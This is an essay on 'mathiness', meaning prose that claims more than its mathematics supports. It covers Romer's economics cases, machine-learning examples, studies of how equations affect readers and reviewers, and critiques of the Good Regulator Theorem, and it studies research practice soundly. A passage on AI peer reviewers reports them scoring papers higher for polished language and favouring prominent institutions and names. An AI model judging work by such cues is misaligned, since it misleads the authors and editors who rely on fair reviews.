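# Mathiness and inflated formalism in alignment writing

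## What is mathiness?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Some of it is mathematical because it concerns systems that nobody can test yet, or properties such as "having a goal" that everyday language leaves vague. Researchers hope exact statements will let them reason about both.

A small example shows what definitions, lemmas and theorems do for an argument when they work. Suppose a writer defines a program as *shutdown-indifferent* if its expected score is the same whether or not someone switches it off. This definition rules out most score-maximising programs, because a program that stops running usually stops scoring. A lemma, a small result used to prove a larger one, might show that such a program becomes shutdown-indifferent if it receives, on shutdown, exactly the score it expects to lose. A theorem might then state that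 a shutdown-indifferent program that maximises its score never gives up any score to block its off switch, since it would gain nothing in return. A reader who doubts this conclusion has to reject a premise (that real systems maximise a score, say) or find an error in the proof. If the writer then describes the program as "willing to accept correction", neither the definition nor the theorem supports that phrase, although both make it seem more credible.

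The economist Paul Romer named this fault in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). Mathiness mixes words with symbols, as mathematical theory does, but it "leaves ample room for slippage between statements" in words and statements in symbols. A similar gap can open between what a model implies and what anyone could measure. Romer took his examples from some of the best-known economists, including Robert Lucas, his doctoral supervisor.

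### Capital and location

Romer's example of good practice is Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth. Solow's word "capital" names one variable in the equations, and it also names a series in the national accounts that measures physical things such as machines and buildings. The equations or the data can therefore contradict a claim about capital in Solow's sense. In 1962, Gary Becker tied "human capital", roughly the skills of workers, to both equations and data in the same way.

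Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott added a new input to production in 2010 and called it "location". The word already had exact meanings in economic geography and in theories of how products differ, but their equations are different, so neither meaning carries over. Location has no unit and corresponds to nothing observable. McGrattan and Prescott assert that a country's supply of it is proportional to its number of residents. Romer points out that output should then rise when the number of dependants rises and the workforce stays the same, yet the equations contain no mechanism that would raise it. The equations also don't specify whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as one more five-year-old.

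The contrast is less clear than Romer makes it. The economist Noah Smith objected that human capital is also hard to measure, and he saw no great difference between it and location. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, "Mathiness", and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations*, the economist Brad DeLong quoted Smith and replied that Solow's model is useful because it rules things out. If each input earns what it adds to output, then accumulating machines and buildings accounts for only a small part of growth per head over a decade or more. Romer's *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker* compares Solow's theory to a coherent but low-resolution map.

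A critic at Econlib objects that Solow's single quantity of capital adds together unlike things, and that no sound way of adding them exists. According to this critic, even Paul Samuelson conceded the point to Joan Robinson, whom Romer holds up as an early practitioner of mathiness. Terms can therefore be tied to the real world more or less closely. National accountants have a convention for adding up machines, which opponents can criticize line by line, but "location" has no such convention.

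In two more of Romer's cases, the wording relies on the authority of known results. "Perfectly Competitive Innovation", a 2008 paper by Michele Boldrin and David Levine, models an innovator who starts out as the only supplier of a new good, and so as a monopolist, but simply requires this monopolist to take the price as given. Lucas, writing in 2009, treated it as known among economists that putting knowledge into books, blueprints and machines does not "by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer replies that any growth model with an expanding variety of capital goods is a counterexample.

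David Andolfatto defended Lucas in a 2015 piece, *in after mathiness of discontent*. He suggested "not necessarily" as a friendlier wording and complained that Romer was arguing about English, not mathematics. The complaint is accurate, but it doesn't answer Romer's charge, because mathiness is a fault in the English that accompanies the mathematics. The friendlier wording would have replaced a claim that has counterexamples with one that has none.

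### Two limits that disagree

Romer's most detailed case, and the easiest to check, is *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014). It models an economy in which people with different levels of productivity divide their time between producing goods and searching for better ideas. A searcher meets other people at random and copies anyone more productive. Copying alone cannot sustain growth if the best knowledge at the start is finite, since everybody would eventually catch up with the leader. Lucas and Moll therefore assume that initial productivity has a Pareto tail, meaning that the share of people above a level z shrinks in proportion to z^(−1/θ), so there is always somebody above z. Growth then settles at θ times the average rate at which people learn from meetings.

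Lucas and Moll acknowledge that the assumption, taken literally, means that all knowledge already exists on the first day. For readers who object to this, they offer a second interpretation "that we argue is observationally equivalent", in which knowledge starts out bounded and new knowledge arrives "at arbitrarily low frequency".

Call the arrival rate β, and let g be the growth rate at date T. Romer's objection is that two different limits hide behind the word "equivalent". An invented function, which neither Lucas and Moll nor Romer uses, shows the trouble in one line:

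g = 0.02(1 − e^(−βT))

| Arrival rate β | T = 30 years | T = 300 | T = 3,000 | T = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.52% | 1.90% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.001 | 0.06% | 0.52% | 1.90% | 2.00% |
| 0.0001 | 0.006% | 0.06% | 0.52% | 1.90% |

Fix any arrival rate and let time run, which means reading along a row, and growth approaches 2%. Fix any date and let the arrival rate shrink, reading down a column, and growth approaches zero. In symbols:

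lim(β→0) lim(T→∞) g = 0.02

lim(T→∞) lim(β→0) g = 0

Other answers are also possible. If T grows just as fast as β shrinks, so that βT stays at 0.69, growth stays at 1%. The limit as T grows and β shrinks together therefore does not exist, and a writer who reports one of these values as "the" growth rate has chosen that value.

Romer's *Appendix* to the paper contains the corresponding result for the economies that Lucas and Moll describe. For any date T and any tolerance ε, there is an arrival rate below which growth stays under ε at every moment up to T. In the invented function, growth up to date T never exceeds 0.02βT, because 1 − e^(−x) is never more than x, so any β below ε/(0.02T) is low enough. Romer also plots growth for a series of arrival rates, and growth at year 300 drops from close to 2% to close to zero as the rate falls. An economist living in that year could tell the two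 kinds of economy apart with ordinary statistics, even though they share a limit at infinite time, which nobody observes.

In their introduction, Lucas and Moll make a narrower claim, that the *asymptotic* behaviour of the productivity distribution is observationally equivalent. The mathematics supports this version, though the word "observationally" then adds little. The idea would also have held with a modest added condition, that the economy has already existed for much longer than the typical wait for new knowledge, however long that wait is (in the table, 300 years is enough when β is 0.01). The claim fails when it allows an "arbitrarily low frequency" at a date anyone could observe. Romer reports that he and others pointed out the discontinuity before publication, and that the passage stayed in.

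### Mistakes, decoration and lemons

Mathiness is different from mathematical error. Romer found a mistake in Lucas's 2009 paper, where a proof needs α/γ to be less than 1. The same page contains the equation γ = αγ/(γ + δ), with all three quantities positive. Dividing by γ and rearranging gives α = γ + δ, so α/γ is greater than 1 and the proof fails. Romer says such oversights are distressingly easy to make and are not a sign of mathiness. A careful reader can find an honest error and identify the wrong line, but slippage can occur even when all the algebra is correct.

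Romer had to repeat the point because many readers thought he was complaining about mathematics in general. In a follow-up post, *Mathiness and Academic Identity*, he wrote that economists should use more mathematics, and that he did not object to strange assumptions or to abstract models that may never be tested against data. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* collected further distinctions drawn by other economists. Dietz Vollrath set aside "decorative math" as an irritating but different fault. It consists of needless additions that make a simple model harder to follow without changing its conclusions. Chris House argued that loose reasoning does little harm on a side issue but matters when it affects the central claim.

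The uncorrected proof made Romer worry about readers. Neither the colleagues who saw the working paper nor the journal's referees and editors had caught the error, and he concluded that people had stopped checking. He connected this to a familiar argument in economics about used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, or "lemon", will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars withdraw them and the average gets worse. Romer argued that the same can happen to mathematical papers. A few lemons do little harm, because readers discount every paper with equations slightly and still find it worth working through the good ones. Once mathiness has wasted their time too often, they stop taking any paper with symbols seriously. Authors then have no reason to do the hard work of linking words to symbols, and only mathiness is left, which is easy to produce and good for entertainment.

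The argument requires that readers cannot easily tell good papers from bad ones, and that bad papers are common enough to make them distrustful. Romer gives reasons to believe the first condition, but his evidence for the second is a handful of papers from one subfield. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Mathiness*, sympathised with Romer but said that the spread of mathiness was a hypothesis worth testing, and that neither his own anecdotes nor Romer's established it.

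### Who is being mathy?

Romer also proposed a motive for mathiness. Growth theorists had disagreed for some twenty years over whether their models should let firms set prices or make every firm take the market price as given. Romer favoured price-setting, unlike the papers he criticised. He called their mathiness academic politics presented as science, and in the post that announced the paper, *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, he described it as a symptom of researchers giving up on reaching agreement. Andolfatto suspected that Romer was simply frustrated that his ideas had not displaced competing ones.

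A dispute that crossed those lines makes it easier to judge whether someone with no stake in the result can make the charge fairly. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty predicts that wealth will grow relative to income as economic growth slows. For wealth W to keep a constant ratio to income Y while the economy grows at rate g, annual saving, sY, must equal gW, so W/Y = s/g. If g halves and the saving rate s stays the same, the ratio doubles. Piketty and Gabriel Zucman used this result in a 2014 paper, noting that s and Y are both net of depreciation, the wearing out of existing capital.

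*Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith (2014), works out what a fixed net saving rate s implies. If growth is g and depreciation is δ, people must save a share s(g + δ)/(g + sδ) of total output. With Romer's figures of 10% for s and 3% for δ, this gross saving rate must rise from 18% to 25% when growth falls from 3% to 1.5%. As growth approaches zero, the rate approaches 100% and consumption approaches zero. Krusell and Smith find no error in Piketty's formula, but they object that he calls it an accounting equation when its prediction comes from a theory of saving they consider implausible.

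Romer sided with them, but his criticism was mild. He praised the data in Piketty and Zucman's paper and guessed that the two had skimped on the theory because readers no longer expected better.

In *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* (2015), DeLong argued that Romer had accused the wrong economists of mathiness, and that Krusell and Smith were guilty of it instead. Their first draft set depreciation at 10% a year. At that rate, a country whose capital is worth four years of output would lose the equivalent of 40% of its annual output to depreciation. With capital worth seven years of output, DeLong's figure for France before 1914, the loss would be 70%. Later drafts lowered the depreciation rate to 5% and raised the growth rate, without any explanation that DeLong could find.

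Krusell had already answered this in June 2014, a year before Romer's paper. In a reply that DeLong printed in *In Which I Continue to Fail to Understand Why Critics of Piketty* (2014), Krusell called the depreciation rate a detail in an example and said the main points held at much lower rates. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* (2014), agreed that the criticism of Piketty does not depend on any particular rate. Marginal Revolution's *Depreciating Capital* (2014) also quotes Krusell as saying that the results about saving hold at any positive rate of depreciation.

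Krusell and Hamilton are right about the limit, and DeLong has a point about the size of the effect. DeLong calculated that, with the gross saving rate held constant, a fall in growth from 3% to 1% raises the ratio of wealth to net income from 3 to 3.75 if depreciation is 10%, and to about 4.7 if it is 3%. The October 2014 draft by Krusell and Smith also contains a slip of the kind that Romer described. They write that the ratio of capital to output rises "only very marginally" as growth falls to zero, but their figures take the denominator from 0.08 to 0.05, which raises the ratio by 60%. In net terms, which Piketty uses, their formula and example values give a ratio of 3.9 at 3% growth and 7.0 at zero growth. That rise is small compared with Piketty's ratio, which goes to infinity, but it is not marginal in the ordinary sense of the word.

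So the word covered two different complaints. One is that a sentence doesn't match the formula next to it. People on both sides can check this, as they can with the 60% or the two limits in Lucas and Moll. The other is that an assumption is far-fetched or a parameter badly chosen. That is an ordinary disagreement in economics, and Romer expressly excluded criticism of a model's assumptions from his definition. By that standard, most of DeLong's charge against Krusell and Smith is not about mathiness, and neither is Krusell and Smith's objection to Piketty's theory of saving, though both may still be good objections.

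Direct replies to Romer from Lucas, Moll, McGrattan, Prescott, Boldrin or Levine are hard to find. The closest is Romer's account of conversations with unnamed sympathisers, excerpted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. He says they conceded that Lucas and Moll had kept quiet about some properties of their mathematics, but replied that all economists do this and readers should beware. This is the accuser's report of the defence, so it deserves little weight. The blog Information Transfer Economics (2015) went further and called Romer's own limit argument the true mathiness.

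### The machine-learning version

Machine learning, from which alignment research borrows much of its vocabulary and many of its habits, adopted the term without Romer's theory of motive. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt list mathiness among four bad patterns in their field. They quote Romer's definition and describe a tangle of formal and informal claims in which vague definitions hide problems in the theory and the appearance of technical depth props up weak arguments in the prose. They suggest the field's rapid growth, a shortage of reviewers and the pull of short-term success as possible causes, but call the causes uncertain. They take their examples from their own papers and from established researchers they admire, without accusing any one camp, and say that one of these patterns does not make a paper bad.

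"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship," by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, describes several forms of mathiness. One is the spurious theorem, which is included to lend authority although its conclusion does not support the paper's main claim. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" in a 2015 paper with Percy Liang that had little to do with the algorithm they were proposing. The best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. It reported strong experimental results and also offered a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl, with no false bottoms to get stuck in. But the paper was written for neural networks, whose training is not a convex problem.

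Other researchers later showed that the proof was also wrong. By Romer's distinction, the faulty proof is only an ordinary error, and the theorem would have been just as irrelevant if the proof had been correct.

Lipton and Steinhardt also object to claims that are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that what makes neural networks hard to train is not local minima (false bottoms) but saddle points, places where the surface is level yet still falls away in some direction. As evidence they cited a physics paper on random surfaces, and wrote that in high dimensions all local minima "are likely to have an error very close to that of the global minimum". This has the sound of a theorem, and it could mean at least two things:

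- For surfaces of the size and type that people study in practice, the gap between a typical local minimum and the global one is a small number.
- As the number of dimensions grows without bound, the gap shrinks to zero, in the sense that the chance of a gap larger than any fixed ε goes to zero.

Numerical evidence can support the first reading at the sizes tested. The second reading needs a proof, which would cover all sufficiently large cases. Lipton and Steinhardt believe the claim was at least partly the numerical one, but they had to guess, as would any reader who wanted to rely on the sentence. They add that Dauphin and colleagues more clearly state, and test, the broader point that minima tend to have lower error than saddle points.

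The last form is applying a theorem too broadly. Machine-learning papers often cite the "no free lunch" theorem to justify rules of thumb that carry no guarantee. In its usual version, the theorem is that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. One can still prove that a method works on particular kinds of problems by making modest, explicit assumptions about those problems.

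Romer's "location" would probably fall under another of Lipton and Steinhardt's four patterns, the misuse of language, which includes technical terms whose everyday meaning implies a claim that nobody has argued for. Mathiness and misuse of language often occur together, since a loaded name is one of the easiest ways to claim more in words than the formula supports.

Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that they "speculate that these patterns are on the rise", and Romer inferred a trend from a few papers and one unnoticed mistake, but none of them counted cases. A count would need a sample of papers from different years and several readers who mark the same passages independently. The dispute over Piketty suggests that the readers would first have to agree not to count bad assumptions as mathiness. Whether mathiness has become more common since 2018, in machine learning or in alignment writing, is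 an open question.

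## Why does weak formal writing get past readers?

Romer worried that readers had stopped checking proofs. Equations may also make research look better to people who could not check them. Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, came to suspect this from the papers he was reading. Some authors used mathematics to make a point that simple logic would have made, some mistook properties of a model for properties of the world, and some seemed to include mathematics for show. Eriksson (2012) tested his suspicion in *The nonsense math effect* by adding a meaningless equation to research abstracts and asking people to rate the research.

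### A meaningless equation

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and some experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from real, well-cited papers, one about food-sharing among Torres Strait islanders and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random for each reader. The added sentence contained a short equation, presented as a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". Eriksson took it from an unrelated 1984 paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentions anything the equation's symbols could stand for.

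Readers scored the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows the average score for the abstract with the equation minus the average for the one without it. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Readers | Advantage (points) | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
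| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall effect is modest, because individual readers' scores varied by far more than 4.7 points, but chance is unlikely to explain it or the differences between fields. The equation raised scores at least as much among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

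Eriksson concludes that the effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. But 16 medical graduates are too few to show that, and the data from the 69 technical graduates would also fit a small advantage of two or three points. He says he did not test whether mathematical training explains the difference between the groups. He also did not include an irrelevant sentence without an equation, so some of the effect may come from technical-sounding text of any kind. A 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, which Eriksson cites, supports this possibility. It found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts, while neuroscientists were unmoved or liked them less.

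Many readers of formal alignment work have technical degrees, like the group that Eriksson's equation did not impress, but they may still miss subtler problems. His equation had nothing to do with the text around it, so anyone who tries to match the symbols to the abstract will notice. In a case like Lucas and Moll's, the symbols mean something and the limit is a real limit, so a reader has to compare one sentence with one formula to find the gap. The referees who let that sentence through were economists who knew the field.

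### Equations and citations

An equation that impresses someone skimming an abstract may put off someone who has to work through the paper. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the displayed equations in 649 papers published in three leading ecology and evolution journals in 1998, and how often other researchers had cited each paper by 2011. After they adjusted for paper length and journal, each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. The reductions compound, so two additional equations per page would be associated with about 48% fewer.

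Most of the drop in citations came from non-theorists. Fawcett and Higginson classed a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract used the word "model" in a suitable sense, which matched their own reading about 85% of the time. Citations from the remaining papers fell by 35% per additional equation. Theoretical papers showed no such drop and cited long, equation-heavy work more than other work.

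Fawcett and Higginson suggested moving some equations to an appendix, where they did not appear to reduce citations. But their estimate for appendices is very imprecise, with a 95% range from 35% fewer citations to 52% more, which includes the 28% drop they found for equations in the main text. They also warned that a main text without its equations may gloss over the model's assumptions. This is the greater worry for mathiness, since a reader who sees only the prose can't compare it with the equations.

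Other biologists objected at once. *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* (Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, 2015) summarises the exchange. Gibbons repeated the analysis with a different adjustment for journal and found that citations *rose* with equation density. Fernandes pointed out that one cannot infer from a correlation that equations were the cause. Kollmer and colleagues then examined 2,000 articles from *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, reasoning that physicists should not be afraid of mathematics. They grouped the articles by equation density and compared average citations. The denser groups had slightly fewer citations, but the difference was well inside the error bars, and they reported no significant effect.

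Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas's error bars showed how widely individual articles varied, which is a poor guide to how precisely the data fix an average. In *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* (2016), Higginson and Fawcett ran their original type of analysis on the same physics data without grouping it, and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. The physicists answered in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* (2016) that the data were too noisy to show any clear trend, and that a trend would not prove a cause anyway.

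Higginson and Fawcett have the stronger argument about statistics, since noisy data can still contain a detectable trend, but Kollmer and colleagues are right about causes. Higginson and Fawcett's model predicts that 45 equation-heavy physics articles would have gained 476 citations with half the density of equations. That prediction holds only if the equations themselves drove readers away. Articles with dense mathematics may instead cover specialised topics that would have few readers however they were written.

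Nobody in this dispute measured whether equations both raise a paper's standing and lower its readership. If they do, that makes it easier for weak formal writing to get past readers. People who read only the abstract give credit for the mathematics, and some who might have noticed that a sentence doesn't match its formula never read the formula. The effect Romer describes in his lemons argument, where readers learn from bad papers to avoid equations, would make this worse.

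### Do equations help a paper get accepted?

Conference reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and rejected submissions, so researchers can look for features that correlate with acceptance.

*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) fits a simple statistical model to dozens of countable features of papers, including length, references and the amount of mathematical notation per thousand words. It uses about 25,000 ICLR papers and a separate set of about 84,000 papers written for many conferences. By the model's weights, a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance would have a chance of about 51.5% in the ICLR set, and about 55% in the larger set, if its notation were one standard deviation higher and its other features were unchanged. If its length were one standard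 deviation greater instead, its chance would be about 62% in both sets. References to numbered equations make almost no difference.

The larger set, where notation matters more, also has less reliable labels. Konan and colleagues counted a paper there as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in the proceedings. Their measure of notation is also crude, because it counts every stretch of typeset mathematics equally, whether it is a single variable name or the statement of a theorem.

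In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) compared the number of equations in more than 8,000 ICLR papers with reviewers' scores. The correlation with the "contribution" score was 0.054. With so many papers, this is unlikely to be due to chance, but equations account for only about 0.3% of the variation in how papers rank. Jung and colleagues found no significant correlation with novelty. Their summary nevertheless groups equations with tables as features that "enhance novelty and contribution", and they advise authors of low-scoring papers to write concisely "with tables/equations". Their tests don't support the claim about novelty, and a correlation can't show that equations improve the contribution score, as they partly concede in their limitations. They also capped the count at ten equations per paper, which hides any difference between a paper with a dozen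 and one with a hundred.

Older evidence from computational linguistics is even thinner. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) searches for phrases that were unusually common in papers accepted by a major conference in 2018, and lists "more mathematics (of a particular kind)" among the patterns. Its only example of this pattern is one hand-picked fragment of notation.

So equations may help a paper a little at machine-learning conferences, if they help at all. None of these correlations can show whether equations impress reviewers or better-prepared papers simply contain more notation.

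Conferences and authors now also use AI models as reviewers, and the evidence on them concerns other surface features. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average score AI reviewers gave to papers by human authors rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after an AI model polished the language in 40% of the text. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) tested four models on economics papers. For papers of equal quality, all four favoured authors from prominent institutions, and three favoured well-known names.

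*PRAIB* (2026) measured how often reviews engage in substance with a paper's equations or formal results. Human reviews did so 42.7% of the time, GPT-5's 75.8%, and DeepSeek's and Gemma's about 30%. These figures don't show whether formalism sways reviewers, since a reviewer who discusses a theorem may be finding fault with it. A direct test would add needless formalism to an otherwise unchanged paper and check whether an AI reviewer's score changes, but such tests are hard to find. The figures are also already dated, because stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.

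### How alignment work gets published and checked

Much conceptual alignment research appears first on LessWrong, a public discussion site, or on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment researchers, and a good deal of it is never published elsewhere. No referee reads a post before it goes up. Readers vote on posts, but their votes don't show whether they followed the proof.

The benefits of formal review are easy to overstate. Konan and colleagues recall two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same submissions. Each committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. The figure for human reviewers in *PRAIB* also means that most reviews don't engage with the mathematics, although some of the papers may have had little to engage with. Conferences do require several people to read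 a paper and its authors to answer them, and forums don't.

A more serious difference is that experiments seldom settle disputes between theories in conceptual alignment research. In most of machine learning, a bad theorem can mislead people only so much, because they can run the method. Engineers could see that Adam trained neural networks well, regardless of whether its convergence theorem held. A theorem about how an idealised agent would treat its off switch lacks this check. It may describe a kind of system that nobody has built, and nobody wants to learn about some of the dangers by trial and error. Researchers can now test some alignment questions on capable models, but the results apply to stronger future systems only by analogy. If a theorem only loosely supports the claims in a paper's prose, there may be no later experiment to reveal the problem.

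That leaves careful reading as a check, and it is unclear who does it. A forum post asked whether anybody was employed full time to follow all the "most promising" formal research on alignment. The questioner used "formal" to mean work with at least some mathematical proofs, and "most promising" to mean mainly the named research agendas of particular people or organisations, excluding anything with beginners' mistakes. The questioner wrote that the field was small, but that perhaps no single person still understood all of it.

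A commenter responded by asking why proofs mattered. The commenter had the impression that the search for formal proofs of safety had failed and was probably hopeless, and that a mathematical gloss on ideas from machine learning or psychology confused people more often than it enlightened them. One forum thread is weak evidence about who reads what, but the response suggests a problem that better proofs would not fix. Some of the people best placed to spot a loose theorem may have decided that formal work in general isn't worth their time, as Romer expected readers to do.

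Authors' incentives may also contribute. A researcher commenting on one of the forums argued that, with no agreed standard of rigour and no metrics, the field rewards new research directions, new terminology, the approval of insiders, and mathematics used "in a way that impresses" but at too low a level to yield a useful claim. But the researcher added that many people in the field believe alignment is the most important research problem there is, and that most of them would not publish something merely for their careers if it drew attention away from better work. Both points are one person's impression. Such sincerity could reduce deliberate padding, but it would do little about slippage that the author hasn't noticed.

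Philanthropic funders, who pay for much of this research, also have to judge it. A grantmaker may have to compare proposals in mathematical logic, probability theory and neural networks, and few people are trained in all three. The organisers of ICLR say in their 2027 submission policies that peer review serves partly to signal credibility to non-experts, who may be unable to judge the technical merit of research but must still make policy and business decisions that depend on it. Someone funding work that exists only as forum posts lacks even that imperfect signal, and can ask an expert or go by appearances. Eriksson's results are a reason to worry about going by appearances, though he tested people on an online marketplace who had nothing at stake, and grantmakers with money to lose may be harder to impress.

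### Criticism in the open

Another advantage of the forums over journals is that anyone can post an objection of any length beneath the work itself, and the author can answer where the same readers will see it. The forum question about full-time readers mentions an example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published a description of the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher, and Wentworth replied that it misdescribed his priorities. The example also shows that an experienced researcher can misread a colleague's agenda, but anyone who followed the discussion could learn of the mistake from Wentworth himself.

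The most detailed critiques of formal alignment work appeared on the forums, where people who had read the original could easily come across them. Economics did worse in the case of Lucas and Moll, where readers of the published article had no way of knowing that anyone had objected.

This kind of checking depends on volunteers, who tend to spend their time on work that is prominent or that they already disagree with. A lesser-known post with a loosely worded theorem may get no comments, and its readers then cannot tell whether people checked the mathematics and found no errors or whether nobody checked it.

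## How can a definition constrain nothing?

A reader can learn very little from a correct proof if its conclusion depends on a definition that excludes nothing. A definition constrains if some possible case fails to meet it. A *vacuous definition* is one that every case meets, or that a writer can adjust to fit any case. Alignment researchers have argued for years about two possible examples, involving the words "model" and "utility".

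The older one comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anyone who wants to control a system well has to model it. They wrote that their theorem made modeling necessary rather than optional. They also thought it gave brain science a theoretical foundation, since a brain regulates things to keep its owner alive.

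### The Good Regulator Theorem

A system is in some state S, and each state has a fixed probability. A regulator responds with an output R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. At an airport, one of Conant and Ashby's examples, S would include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, R would be what happens in the control tower, and Z would be the resulting events, good or bad.

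Conant and Ashby first describe good regulation as keeping Z within a set of good outcomes, but their theorem uses a different aim, making Z as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 bits if Z always takes the same value and 2 bits if Z takes four values equally often. Imran Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a regulator could meet the second aim but not the first by forcing Z to the same bad value every time.

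Suppose S is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and Z = (S + R) mod 4, the remainder when S + R is divided by 4. A regulator that always outputs 0 leaves Z equal to S, with 2 bits of entropy. The rule R = −S mod 4 brings the entropy down to 0:

| S | Z if R is always 0 | R = −S mod 4 | Z under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

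The proof depends on a lemma that, in any given state, all the outputs an optimal regulator ever uses lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in one state the regulator sometimes uses r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. It could then use the output that leads to the more common of the two outcomes overall a little more often in that state. This would move the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ further apart, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In the example, suppose a regulator follows the rule in the table except in state 1, where it tosses a coin to choose between R = 3 and R = 0. Z is then 1 in an eighth of cases and 0 in the rest, and the entropy is about 0.54 bits. Following the table in state 1 as well brings the entropy back to 0.

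The theorem follows quickly. All the outputs that an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome, so keeping only one of them doesn't change the entropy. This leaves a rule that assigns one output to each state, R = h(S), which Conant and Ashby call the simplest optimal regulator. They write that it is a model of the system because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

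The word "model" seems tolerable for the rule in the table, because the rule gives each state a different output and someone who saw only R could work out S. But the definition requires only a function, and a function may give every state the same output. Suppose Z depends on R alone, say Z = R. Then a regulator that always outputs 0 is optimal, and it counts as a model of the system even though its output carries no information about S.

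There are 4⁴ = 256 functions from four states to four outputs, and all of them meet the definition. Each is also optimal for some problem, since any function h achieves zero entropy if Z is 0 when R = h(S) and 1 otherwise. The theorem still has some content, because the lemma rules out optimal regulators that randomize between different outcomes. But few people would express that fact about randomness by saying that a regulator must be a model.

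The word "every" in the title is also too strong. If Z = (S + R) mod 2, two of the four outputs work equally well in each state, and a regulator that tosses a coin between them is optimal without being a function of S. The mathematician John Baez pointed out in a 2016 blog post that the paper does not show what its title claims. Conant and Ashby had conceded the point about "every" in the text, writing that some optimal regulators are not models but that these are all "unnecessarily complex". Thobani doubts that they all are, since a noiseless regulator may take more work to build than a noisy one.

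Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was an elastic word. Their examples range from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a subway map that preserves only the connections, and they find no natural point at which models stop. They admit it might seem that one could make "practically any assertion one likes" true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions. They answer that the case they chose is complete enough to deserve a statement of its own. But the abstract describes the regulator as "isomorphic" to the system, which normally means that the two match one to one, and the constant regulator shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

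### What the regulator can see

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He objects, among other things, that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly. Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but their proof lets it choose a separate response to each state, as if it could always tell the states apart.

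The lemma can fail without this assumption. Suppose the regulator in the table can sense only whether S is odd or even. The best it can then do is 1 bit, which it achieves by outputting 0 when S is even and 1 when S is odd, so that Z is either 0 or 2. A regulator that tosses a coin between 1 and 3 whenever S is odd does equally well. In state 1, the coin-tossing regulator sometimes produces 2 and sometimes 0, which the lemma forbids. The proof fails because the regulator cannot change its behaviour in state 1 without also changing it in state 3.

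Wentworth also objects that a regulator can count as a model of a system just by copying its input. If Z = (S − R) mod 4, for example, the identity function, which returns S unchanged, is optimal. That regulator would count as a model of the system however complicated the system was.

Thobani calls this kind of objection a triviality argument, meaning one that shows a proposed definition covers cases nobody would want it to cover. In one of his examples, a golfer plays on ground that slopes so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a good regulator and, by Conant and Ashby's definition, a model of where the hole is. Thobani also shows that the definition matters because researchers cite the theorem for much stronger claims than the one Conant and Ashby proved. In 2013, the psychologist Martin Seligman and colleagues cited it as proof that a brain must build and use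 a model of its environment. They meant a model that can simulate possible futures. A 2020 paper of advice for new robotics students cites it to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

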